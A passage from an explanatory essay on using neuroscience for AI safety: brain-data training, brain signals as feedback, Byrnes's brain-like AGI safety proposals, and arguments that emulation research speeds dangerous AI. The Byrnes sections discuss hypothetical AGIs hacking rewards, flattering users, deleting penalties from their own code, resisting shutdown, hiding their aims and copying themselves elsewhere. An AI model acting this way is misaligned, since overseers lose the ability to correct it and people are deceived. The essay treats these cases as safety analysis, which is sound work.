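Only the first two need brain recordings to train on. Mineault and colleagues tentatively think that good models of single neurons in the visual areas of mice and macaques are feasible with two or three hours of recording per session, if researchers pool data from many animals. They call the path to humans more speculative. Fine-tuning on human brain data is already possible, but as of 2024 they had not seen a clear demonstration directly relevant to AI safety.

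### Making vision networks harder to fool

Researchers first tried to make AI safer with brain data in computer vision, where networks are known to be fooled by changes to an image that no person would notice. For example, a good image classifier can confidently label a slightly altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Animals don't seem to be fooled this way, so several teams used recordings of animal brain activity to train or design more robust networks. Mineault and colleagues collected the results.

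| Recordings | Use in the network | Test | Accuracy gain over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Match the similarity patterns in the mouse's responses | Random noise on small greyscale images | 12.9–22.5% |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area | Match the overall pattern of responses | Weak adversarial changes | 9.6–20.9% |
| 102 neurons in macaque V1 | Constrain the network's first stage to work like V1 | Strong adversarial changes | 18.1–37.1% |
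| 458 neurons in macaque V1 | Predict the neurons' responses while also naming objects | Distorted images | 9.0% |

These are large gains from very few neurons, but most of the studies compared their networks with ones that had no defence. The standard defence is adversarial training, which requires no animals. Engineers generate misleading images and train the network to label them correctly.

Mineault and colleagues compared training on brain data with adversarial training in a simulation. They trained a small network to resist attacks, used it as a stand-in for the brain, and trained student networks to copy this teacher. With the smallest training set, students that learned only the teacher's answers were right 45% of the time under attack. Students that also matched its internal activity reached 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Adding activity matching to adversarial training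 raised accuracy by at most one percentage point, which engineers could probably also get by doubling the training compute.

The simulation's conditions were also more favorable than those of real experiments, since the researchers could measure every unit in the teacher exactly and generate as much data as they liked. When they added noise to the teacher's activity in a second set of simulations, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. A digital twin might help by filtering the noise out of real recordings.

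Recordings from animals can improve a safety property, but an easier method provides most of the benefit. Brain data might still be useful if they showed how brains resist attacks, because engineers could then copy the method without more recordings. To learn this, researchers would have to measure how neurons respond to the misleading images themselves, which Mineault and colleagues identify as a bottleneck.

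### Speech and language models

Work on human language has grown quickly since 2024. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned three families of speech model, with about 90 million parameters each, to predict fMRI scans of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. They trained on the brain loss alone, without L_task.

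In two of the three families, the match with the brain's late language regions improved by about 30% on a story held back from training. The third, Whisper, showed no significant gain there. In all three, the match depended less on the sounds of speech after tuning. The tuned models also did better on nearly all the ordinary tasks tested, such as recognising words and understanding commands. Emotion recognition was the exception, improving slightly in one family and getting slightly worse in the other two.

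The experiment had good controls. Models trained on scans in shuffled order did not improve, so the gain depended on matching each passage with the right scan. More training on the audio alone barely improved performance on the ordinary tasks. Training the models to imitate a speech model roughly nine times their size helped somewhat, but generally less than the brain data did. However, training them to imitate a text model improved the same two tasks that brain-tuning improved most, and text models are much easier to obtain than brain scans.

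Later studies have mostly extended the method. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) trains a separate model for each participant because the number of usable points in the scan varies between people. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) and *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) report better predictions of brain activity. ECoG records from electrodes on the surface of the brain, so the last result suggests that a model can learn something from fMRI about the brain's response to language that isn't just an artifact of the scanner. "Brain alignment" in the 2025 title means similarity to brain activity, not alignment in the safety sense.

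Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used both terms of the objective, with the brain term weighted 100 times as heavily as the language term. They worked with BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and with scans of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show. They made three versions of each model:

1. A "misaligned" version, which they trained to keep its language ability while losing information that predicts the brain.
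2. A control, which went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order.
3. A brain-tuned version, which they trained to predict the brain better.

They then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. Overall, the misaligned models did worse than the controls, though the results for GPT-2 were weak or inconsistent. The brain-tuned models beat the controls in every setting, but the controls had been trained to remove information and the brain-tuned models to add it, so the two differed in more than the order of the scans. The original models, with no fine-tuning, still did better than the brain-tuned ones in some settings.

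Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned models may be safer, but they measured competence at language. None of these speech and language experiments tested whether a model became more honest or less likely to cause harm. If brain-tuning mainly makes models better at language, it is capabilities research with a possible but unmeasured safety benefit.

### An attempt with moral judgements

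The closest test of a safety property gave a null result. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several small language models on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions, with and without brain scans. The scans came from people who read about harmful, impure or neutral acts and rated how wrong each one was.

Adding the scans did not consistently improve accuracy. RoBERTa-large averaged 80.6% with them and 79.0% without, but individual runs ranged from about 50% to over 90%. The largest model, DeBERTa, averaged 52.9% with the scans and 64.1% without, although this came from only a few runs. The training also did not significantly increase the models' similarity to the brain, so the experiment can't show whether more brain-like models would have better moral judgement. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have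 been too little data.

### Brain signals as feedback

Developers already train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. A rating doesn't record whether the person was confident, bored or uneasy about something they couldn't put into words. Brain-computer interfaces might pick up some of this.

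Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain". The chatbot would maximise

r + α·B − β·D

where r is the usual predicted rating, B is a signal from brain regions that assign value, and D measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original version. Signals of confidence could also give more weight to ratings that people were sure about. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, argues that adding EEG headsets to rating sessions that developers already pay for would cost little. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiment.

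Parts of this approach already exist. When people see a machine make a mistake, their brains produce an involuntary "error potential" that EEG can detect. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), decoders trained on twelve people's EEG supplied extra rewards to a learning system. For nearly all twelve, it learned faster than a system with only sparse rewards, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. Almost any informative extra reward should help a system that rarely gets one, so this is a weak test. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out that earlier systems often reduced the signal to "error" or "no error" and needed calibrating for each user. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes using a classifier to estimate from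 EEG how satisfied a user is with a generated image, then using that estimate to steer the next image. The interface is meant to help people who have difficulty speaking or moving.

Training a chatbot with Donoso's formula requires a brain signal for its answers, which may number in the millions. If people's brains supply the signal directly, people have to look at the new answers in every round of training. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse and eye movements as feedback instead and has the same limitation, though a mouse costs much less than a brain scanner. If a second model predicts the brain signal, the chatbot may learn to exploit that model's errors, as it can with an ordinary reward model. The brain signal also may not measure the right thing. People enjoy flattery, and a chatbot rewarded for activity in their valuation regions might learn to flatter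 them even when they would give the flattery a low rating on reflection.

The group that came third at the 2023 Oxford workshop did not try to pick a winner among such ideas. According to Foresight Institute, it proposed to test many approaches in parallel, for less than $1 million and in under six months each. One idea was to enhance people's abilities. Another was to use autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data, to discourage a superintelligent AI from representing states that no human brain could be in. The group treated the choice as a "multi-armed bandit", the problem of a gambler facing many slot machines with unknown odds. In a standard version of the method it chose, each approach gets the score

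average result so far + c·√(ln N / n)

where N is the total number of trials, n is the number for that approach, and c sets the value of exploring. Approaches with few trials get a bonus, which shrinks as evidence comes in, so the programme starts broad and narrows to the best performers. The group would have counted it as a success to rule out most of the methods.

This is a sensible way to spend money under uncertainty, but it relies on seeing how well each approach works after every trial. A six-month experiment can show that EEG predicts people's preferences, but not that the method would keep a much more capable AI safe. The programme would therefore have to rank approaches by a substitute, such as decoding accuracy, and might end up favouring whatever is easiest to measure.

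### Whether ordinary data would do as well

Brain data are noisy, and researchers need long recordings from each person to learn how that person's brain activity maps onto a network. Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours per person and ideally hundreds. One project scanned people while they watched six seasons of *Friends*, about 50 hours, and early results suggest that the data can improve models of hearing. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) estimates that a single general-purpose model of brain activity needs tens of thousands of hours. It also warns that treating brain data as a resource for training AI will encourage companies to collect them well beyond clinics and laboratories. Donoso, too, wants stronger consent and privacy rules, since brain recordings contain things people never chose to express.

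Behaviour is a strong alternative to brain recordings as a source of training data. Mineault and colleagues set a benchmark of 10 bits per second, an estimate of the maximum rate at which many kinds of deliberate behaviour convey information. Speech may reach 39. Surgically implanted electrodes have decoded speech at 9 to 13 bits per second, and fMRI has reached about 7 for text. EEG, which needs only a headset, manages just over 1 for free spelling. It reaches about 17 when users look at flickering targets, but this reveals little about their judgements. These figures mostly measure how quickly people can send a message on purpose, so they may understate what a recording reveals about unspoken reactions. But they make it hard to justify brain data as an efficient replacement for asking people questions.

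People's answers to carefully chosen questions can also provide some of the benefits of brain data, without brain scans. In one line of research, people judge which of several images are most alike, and engineers use their answers to reorganise a vision model's representations. The resulting models need fewer examples to learn new categories and perform better on unfamiliar images. In another, people click on the important parts of a picture, and models trained to attend to those parts are more resistant to some adversarial attacks.

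Mineault and colleagues therefore want to find a specific use for brain data before anyone pays for large-scale recording. Brain data would be worth collecting if they became cheaper per bit than behavioural data, or if they contained information that behaviour can't reveal. The second condition looks more promising for safety. People may be unable to explain a moral intuition, and may hide malice or flatter a superior. In such cases, brain data might show a mismatch between what they think and what they do.

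### Representing values and acting on them

Even with perfect data, a network could know what people value without wanting it, because L_brain only measures whether the network contains information that predicts the brain. It doesn't control what the network does with that information.

This gap matters less for perception than for values. A network whose representation of a chihuahua is robust to small changes will usually also label the chihuahua correctly, because the task rewards the right label. With values, the task may reward the wrong thing. For example, a model trained to sell insurance can use an accurate representation of its customers' worries whether or not it cares about the customers.

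Defenders can answer that brain data could supervise how a model decides as well as how it understands. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a language model to generate hidden "brain tokens", which predict what a person's brain would be doing at each step of a problem, and making the model's answer depend on them. They also suggest recording people as they play games that involve cooperation and betrayal, such as *Diplomacy*. Brain tokens would tie the human-like representation to the output more closely than a readout layer does, though the rest of the network could still learn to use the tokens for its own task.

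## Designing AGI that learns and is motivated like a brain

Training a network on brain data can teach it what people value without making it value the same things. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, studies where a brain's wants come from. In his 15-part series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, finished in 2022 and revised in January 2026, he supposes that someone may one day build AGI that learns and thinks on the same principles as a human brain, and asks how people could use it safely.

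In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of the series, Byrnes predicts that brain-like AGI would by default have "radically nonhuman motivations", and dangerous ones. His definition covers only the ingredients of human intelligence, which engineers might copy from the brain or reinvent independently. He expects them to leave out whatever they can, and points out that some highly intelligent people have no sense of smell and some people live independently without a cerebellum. A company that wants a tireless engineer might consider guilt and affection just as unnecessary.

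He also thinks builders would need much less neuroscience than people assume. *"Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" series just finished* (2022) compares the knowledge they need to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which is far easier than understanding everything the trained network has learned.

### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part "learns from scratch", meaning it starts with nothing useful stored, like an empty memory or a neural network with random connections. He estimates that the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain by volume. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that evolution has largely fixed in advance.

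Learning from scratch is different from plasticity. Almost any program changes some stored values as it runs. A video game, for example, keeps track of a player's health without learning anything. The steering subsystem can change with experience in similarly limited ways.

According to Byrnes, the two subsystems together run a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and uses it to try out plans before acting. An "actor" proposes thoughts and plans, and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The loop goes roughly like this:

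1. The cortex builds its world model by learning to predict what the senses will report next.
2. The actor proposes a plan, such as going to the kitchen.
3. The critic estimates the plan's value. The brain pursues plans that score well and drops the others.
4. The steering subsystem supplies a reward or a punishment, for example a reward when a hungry person eats.
5. The critic corrects its estimates, which changes what will seem appealing next time.

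In the textbook version, the size of the correction depends on the prediction error

δ = r + γV′ − V

where V is the critic's estimate before a step, r is the reward, V′ is the estimate afterwards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Suppose the critic valued the trip to the kitchen at 2, the meal brings a reward of 5, and the critic expects nothing further. Then δ is 3, and the critic raises its estimate. Some dopamine neurons respond in a way that closely resembles δ. Byrnes expects the brain's full algorithm to be a variation that nobody has invented yet.

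On this account, every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. He also cites small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and aggression. The MuZero argument shows only that some reward is necessary. An animal rewarded only with food and warmth might still learn to help others because helping got it fed, but it would stop when helping no longer brought those rewards. The rodent evidence is a better reason to believe in a separate drive to care.

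### How an innate reaction attaches to a learned idea

If the cortex starts out nearly blank, genes cannot specify which of its neurons will represent a friend or a joke. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who explains Byrnes's theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would almost certainly feel ashamed, and the shame would come largely from the steering subsystem, which contains no representation of scientists or professional respect. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

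Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal in the steering subsystem from activity in the learning subsystem. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples:

1. Someone tickles a baby. Circuits in the hypothalamus detect mild signs of danger without any sign of serious trouble, and trigger laughter. Researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.
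2. Some pattern of cortical activity represents the game. The laughter assessor strengthens its connections from neurons that help to predict the laughter and weakens the rest.
3. The next time fingers approach, the assessor predicts laughter before they arrive, and the steering subsystem can respond to the prediction.
4. As the child's concepts become more abstract, the assessor comes to respond to peekaboo, then teasing, and eventually jokes, in which the "danger" is only a moment of confusion or social discomfort.

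A simple textbook rule would be enough for the second step. Let xᵢ be the activity of cortical neuron i and wᵢ the strength of its connection to the assessor. The assessor's prediction p is the sum of all the wᵢxᵢ, and y is 1 if laughter occurs and 0 if it doesn't. After each event, wᵢ changes by

α(y − p)xᵢ

where α sets the speed of learning. If a single neuron represents the game and α is 0.5, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three games. A neuron that is also active when nobody laughs loses strength on those occasions. The rule works without any information about which neuron represents tickling.

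Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors for reactions such as goosebumps, crying and fleeing, plus one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. Shame would presumably work the same way, with early experiences of disapproval training an assessor that later responds to the thought of a respected colleague's frown. Marblestone finds this fascinating but cautions that nobody has fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

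### Why rewards are the central problem

A brain-like AGI's source code would include a reward function, the rule that determines which outcomes count as good, and its programmers could choose any rule they wanted. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes argues that the wrong rule would produce an AGI indifferent to whether people lived or died, and that nobody knows the right one.

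Reinforcement learning finds whatever scores well, which may not be what the programmers intended. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), also by Byrnes, recalls a student project that evolved programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One program won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. This was harmless, but a system that plans in the real world could find equally unexpected solutions. If an AGI is rewarded whenever a supervisor presses an "approve" button, it can earn presses by being helpful or by kidnapping the supervisor's children. The AGI might understand that nobody wanted this, but its reward function would not include what they did want.

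Replacing the button with a model trained to recognise good behaviour doesn't remove the problem. When engineers search for the image that a classifier rates most highly, they get bizarre patterns unlike anything in the training data. An AGI that maximised such a model's score would probably produce equally strange results.

The AGI could also learn the wrong goals from a good reward function, because it acts on what it has learned to value so far. For example, a severe penalty for harming people would not have shaped the goals of an AGI that had never harmed anyone. A sufficiently capable AGI might then delete the penalty from the code before it ever took effect.

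Researchers currently handle such failures by switching the system off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to support impressive and profitable products, until an AGI can plan well enough to treat a shutdown as an obstacle. It might then conceal its aims and copy itself elsewhere. He attributes this danger to preferences about the distant future, because power and survival help to satisfy almost any of them. He expects an AGI with no such preferences to achieve little and lose out to products from less cautious companies. Humans have a mixture of these and other preferences and still built a global economy, so a mixture might also work for AGI.

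Humans are his main reason for thinking that a solution exists. In his view, human brains choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless all the time. He attributes this to an unusual reward function that depends on a person's thoughts as well as on what happens to them. Evolution found it by testing a vast number of variations, each over a whole lifetime. AI developers can't repeat that search, because even one large training run is expensive and they would need millions, but they may be able to learn from the reward function that evolution found.

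### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

In *Two paths forward*, a later post in the series, Byrnes describes two ways to choose an AGI's reward function. Developers of "controlled AGI" would decide exactly what its goal should be, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, or doing whatever its supervisor asks. They would then look for a reward function that produces this goal, and probably use interpretability tools to check the result.

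Nature contains no example of a mind that someone has controlled in this way, so such control may be impossible. Interpretability would help, but Byrnes warns against relying on it. A brain-like AGI could have millions of learned concepts, some as hard to put into words as the habits of a charismatic salesperson. It would also keep learning, so inspectors would have to pause it repeatedly, while a careless competitor could let its own AGI run at full speed.

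Developers of "social-instinct AGI" would find out how the innate circuits behind human compassion and moral feeling work, weaken or remove the undesirable ones, and install the rest, instead of choosing the AGI's goals directly. Their confidence would come from knowing how the AGI had acquired its goals. Byrnes is more optimistic about this route than about controlled AGI, since it sometimes works in humans, but he wants people to pursue both. Developers could combine them, for instance by giving a controlled AGI some social instincts as a safeguard against wildly unexpected behaviour.

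The safety argument for social-instinct AGI is weaker than the one for an accurate upload, because no person's track record would apply to such an AGI. It would probably have no human body or community, and it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain. Its instincts would also be incomplete. Byrnes suggests that developers can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry responsible for 80% of human social behaviour. They would therefore need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes compares this theory to a whole textbook that nobody has written.

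A loving upbringing would not make up for missing instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great care in human families, and some cases ended in serious injuries. The AGI would also keep learning after its upbringing ended. Byrnes advises developers to start by assuming that its innate drives and the real world will eventually matter more than its upbringing. He adds that the upbringing could still matter, because an AGI might take irreversible actions or edit its own code while it still had its early desires. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, a 2017 paper by Jilk and colleagues, proposes installing human social instincts first and then raising the AGI in a family. Byrnes thinks this upbringing would probably work but doubts that it is necessary.

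Competition threatens both routes. Companies might gradually loosen the controls on a controlled AGI to make it faster, or replace a generous social-instinct AGI with a selfish one.

### What reverse-engineering would have to deliver

In July 2026, Byrnes published long notes on aligning AGI through human-like social drives. He argues that a list of instincts would not be enough. The AGI would also need concepts that correspond to human emotions, in a form its reward code can recognise. It would have to apply those concepts when it noticed or thought about people, and those thoughts would have to trigger the right rewards. Giving the AGI such concepts is especially difficult because nobody has a detailed working model of human emotions. A human connectome might help researchers build one, but only with an enormous amount of interpretation.

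Two drives are central to Byrnes's plan. "Sympathy Reward" makes other people's happiness feel good and their suffering feel bad. "Approval Reward" makes it feel good when another person seems pleased, so people want others to like them and what they are doing. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. In time, people can also want the approval of someone absent or even fictional, and take pride in behaving well when nobody is watching. Byrnes relates Approval Reward to AI alignment in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025).

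Byrnes thinks that sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AGI that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce suffering might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AGI respect people's wishes and social norms, but an AGI that craved admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes reasons that very weak sympathy would have no effect and overwhelming sympathy would override everything else, so some setting in between should be about right. But sympathy might become dangerous before it became strong enough to be useful.

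The AGI would also have to apply these drives to the right things. Human social instincts respond to cues such as faces and voices, and people disagree about whether to extend their sympathy to flies. An AGI that applied these drives too narrowly might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, while one that applied them too broadly might divert resources from people to the supposed welfare of teddy bears.

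More worryingly, decent behaviour may depend on some chance of getting caught. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. An AGI powerful enough to be certain of escaping detection would lose that restraint. But he also readily annoys people by disagreeing when he is confident that he is right, which suggests that he values honesty for its own sake. From this introspection, which is weak evidence, he concludes that some virtuous motives could survive extreme differences in power, but only if the motivational system has the right design.

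### An honest adviser

Byrnes's favourite plan in the July notes is to build an AGI that wants to work out what humanity should do about superintelligence and to explain the options frankly. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and admits it resembles him. The AGI would have read-only access to books and websites and would talk to people, but would not act on its conclusions.

He suggests two ways to make an AGI proud of being honest. In the "person-first" version, it admires people who value honesty and wants their approval. But it might learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns approval. He prefers the "desire-first" version, which begins with an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers and then to take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AGI that loved understanding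 things might come to take pride in explaining them truthfully.

The plan avoids some problems with the alternatives. An AGI that wanted to please its users would flatter them, and people already find mistaken alignment plans convincing. One that acted independently to protect the world would need a nearly perfect idea of what a good future looks like. But the adviser has to care enough about the future to give useful advice, without caring so much that it escapes to carry out the advice itself. People may also ignore it if it recommends something unpleasant. Byrnes says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives seem even worse to him.

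It also does not resolve a dilemma about learning. If outside signals keep updating an AGI's sense of what is honest, its desires may drift towards whatever produces the signals. If the updates stop, its old reactions may be wrong for unforeseen situations and technologies.

Byrnes wants "reward function design" to become a research field. The January revision gives it four stars out of five as a priority. He complains that reinforcement learning researchers have always been more interested in how to maximise rewards than in which rewards to choose. Existing ideas include rewarding curiosity and inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, and he would like dozens more.

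### Leaving out the cruelty

Human drives also produce spite, domination and revenge. Byrnes believes that compassion for friends and enjoyment of other people's misfortune come from separable circuits, so developers might be able to strengthen the first and switch off the second. An AGI would not need spite to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough.

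However, he warns that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate. His theory also implies that the brain briefly simulates another person's feeling to respond to it. An AGI that lacked a major emotion might therefore fail to sympathise properly with people who felt it. He thinks developers might have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training.

Another objection is that imitating human instincts may be unnecessary. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's restraints need not use human concepts or drives, as long as they make it behave safely whenever it actually has a chance to go rogue. The essay concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its restraints happen to allow. Byrnes would probably agree that human instincts aren't the only solution, since he says it would be surprising if the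 best plan were the biological one. He favours starting with them because people have a lot of experience of how they go wrong.

### Marblestone's "sweet lesson" and the disputed neuroscience

Marblestone gives a broader reason to study the steering subsystem. In 2019, the AI researcher Rich Sutton described the "bitter lesson" that general methods with huge amounts of computing power beat carefully designed ones, including those inspired by the brain. Marblestone accepts that AI developers have largely mastered two of the three ingredients of a learning system, its architecture and its learning rules, but thinks they know much less about the third, its training signals. His proposed "sweet lesson" is that the brain produces training signals as well as learning from them, and that AI researchers could learn from how it produces them.

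Marblestone imagines researchers comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to see what produces friendliness. He suggests that this could also make Geoffrey Hinton's hope that AI might have a maternal instinct testable. In humans, that instinct lets a baby strongly influence a much more capable mother. Marblestone warns against overselling the approach, which would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years. What works for a human brain also might not work for a superintelligence.

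Several findings support the division into learner and teacher. A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put detailed instructions. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to particular compartments of a learning centre, so even a small brain seems to use many teaching signals. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own notes with a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how closely the two match. When a male sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The songbird findings are probably the best evidence that rewards can depend on something an animal has learned and on its social situation.

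None of these findings shows that the cortex starts out nearly blank. A brain could have both an elaborate innate teacher and innate knowledge in the cortex. Some people compare evolution to pretraining, which would mean that the cortex has useful abilities from the start. Byrnes, who thinks the cortex learns from scratch, lists the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum as likely opponents. He lists Randall O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed learning from scratch, as a supporter, and probably Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George. Byrnes calls the list a caricature, so it is a poor guide to how opinion divides.

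The dispute has consequences for safety. If Byrnes is right, researchers could find the source of human kindness in a small part of the brain and might need to copy only a few of its circuits. If the cortex also contains innate social knowledge, an AGI with a blank cortex and copied drives would lack something that human kindness depends on, and its developers might not know what was missing.

### Whether AGI will be brain-like

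Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AGI would learn mainly by pursuing rewards. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models can become generally intelligent, Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. In a *Nature* commentary reported by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

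Byrnes replies that passing difficult exams is a poor test. He asks whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, without any human help. In January 2026, he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. Critics say he is asking too much, and one response is titled *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*. A commenter there replies that humanity is formidable mostly because of people who can do things that most humans can't. That is a fair point about assessing danger, but it also implies that a system could fail Byrnes's test and still be as capable as most people.

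More fundamentally, he claims that language models lack an ability to "figure things out" over long periods and will never acquire it. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he discusses the reinforcement learning that developers now add after the initial training, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that even if this took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learns.

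One commenter replied that a model's goals and reasoning habits may take up very little information and still matter more than millions of facts. Byrnes broadly agreed and gave an example of a small change with a large effect. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed with probability 0.1²⁰, which is effectively never. If practice raises the figure to 95%, the model will succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Byrnes would not call this a new kind of reasoning, but a person with the problem would now get a solution after a few attempts instead of none.

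He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after training for up to 72 hours. In July 2026, he argued that language models' recent mathematical results were different because experts could quickly understand them using concepts they already had. He compared this with number theory, which people built up from nothing over generations.

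These results still make Byrnes's position harder to defend. They include answers to the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In the second case, by Byrnes's own account, mathematicians were still a little puzzled about how the model had found its answer. If "figuring things out" means solving problems that have defeated the best human experts, AI can do it. Byrnes can still say that no AI has built a new field of mathematics from nothing or run a large company unaided for years. But even a system that could build such a company would need years to prove it, so the lack of an example from recent models is only weak evidence that they can't. He also admits he finds it hard to turn the supposed limitation into concrete predictions, which is a good reason not to be confident that it is permanent.

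The friendliness of current models is less of a problem for Byrnes's theory. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer had been surprised that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code became so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes expects a qualitatively different kind of AI to come next, and his theory predicts that current models will be relatively well behaved because they mostly imitate people. By the same reasoning, more reinforcement learning would make models less safe, even if they never resembled a brain.

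Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. In the 2024 version of his opening post, he put the chance that AGI will be brain-like enough for his series to be very relevant at well over 50%. He conceded in the same post that if systems like today's were going to become AGI within about five years, there would almost certainly be no need to think about brain-like AGI. He considered that unlikely, but it looks much more plausible now than it did in 2024. His work on rewards could still be useful in that case, because it applies to any AGI that learns its goals through reinforcement learning. The plan to copy human social instincts depends much more on someone building an AGI with a brain-like structure that can hold them.

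## Whether brain research would speed up dangerous AI

Researchers would have to learn a great deal about how brains work to copy a person, or only a person's social instincts. Someone else could use the same knowledge to build a more capable AI with no human instincts. The research would produce useful discoveries for years before it produced uploads, if it ever did, so the harm could easily come before the benefit.

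*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, argues that the research will speed up dangerous AI by default. Its author objects to what researchers would have to make before they could upload a person, not to uploading itself. An uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, but the author considers unaligned AGI dangerous enough to justify that risk.

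### The argument about partial emulations

A partial brain emulation is software that reproduces some of the brain's parts or capacities but not a whole person. The author uses the term broadly, for anything that captures some of what makes human brains so effective. It need not speak or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the methods for making one. The argument goes roughly like this:

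1. Some parts of the brain are much harder to measure and model than others, so researchers will understand some of them years before the rest.
2. They will therefore be able to build many kinds of partial emulation before anyone can build an upload.
3. AI developers won't need the missing parts. They can enlarge a partial emulation, combine it with an ordinary network and train the result until it does something useful.
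4. The knowledge will reach them, because a project this large cannot keep its methods secret for long.
5. The safety benefit comes only when the copy is almost completely human, since a less complete one could be capable without being kind.
6. Solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem therefore does harm, and a project that makes real progress will most likely stop somewhere in that range.

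The percentages are illustrative. What matters is how likely a project is to finish. Suppose a successful upload would do an amount of good B, a project that stalls partway does an amount of harm H, and the chance of finishing is p. The project is worth starting if

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H)

If success would do as much good as stalling would do harm (B = H), p has to be above 50%. If success would do ten times as much good, p only has to be above about 9%. This calculation favors emulation because it leaves out the harm a successful project could do if someone used the partial emulations it produced along the way.

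Partial emulations will almost certainly come first, because neuroscience has gathered its data piece by piece. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fly brain but still know very little about plasticity in any animal. The author points out that a team could in theory have spent 95% of its time building a scanner that produced no data, and then collected all the data at once.

It is much less certain whether AI developers could use partial emulations. The author has the impression that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be right, but it also means that the historical record can't count as evidence against the argument. The author admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience and to having formed most of these opinions recently.

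The argument also depends partly on how emulation research is defined. The term here means research that helps people reproduce, in a computer, the brain algorithms behind human intelligence. Such research is AGI research almost by definition, so the practical question is which real projects fit the description.

### Attempts to skip the middle

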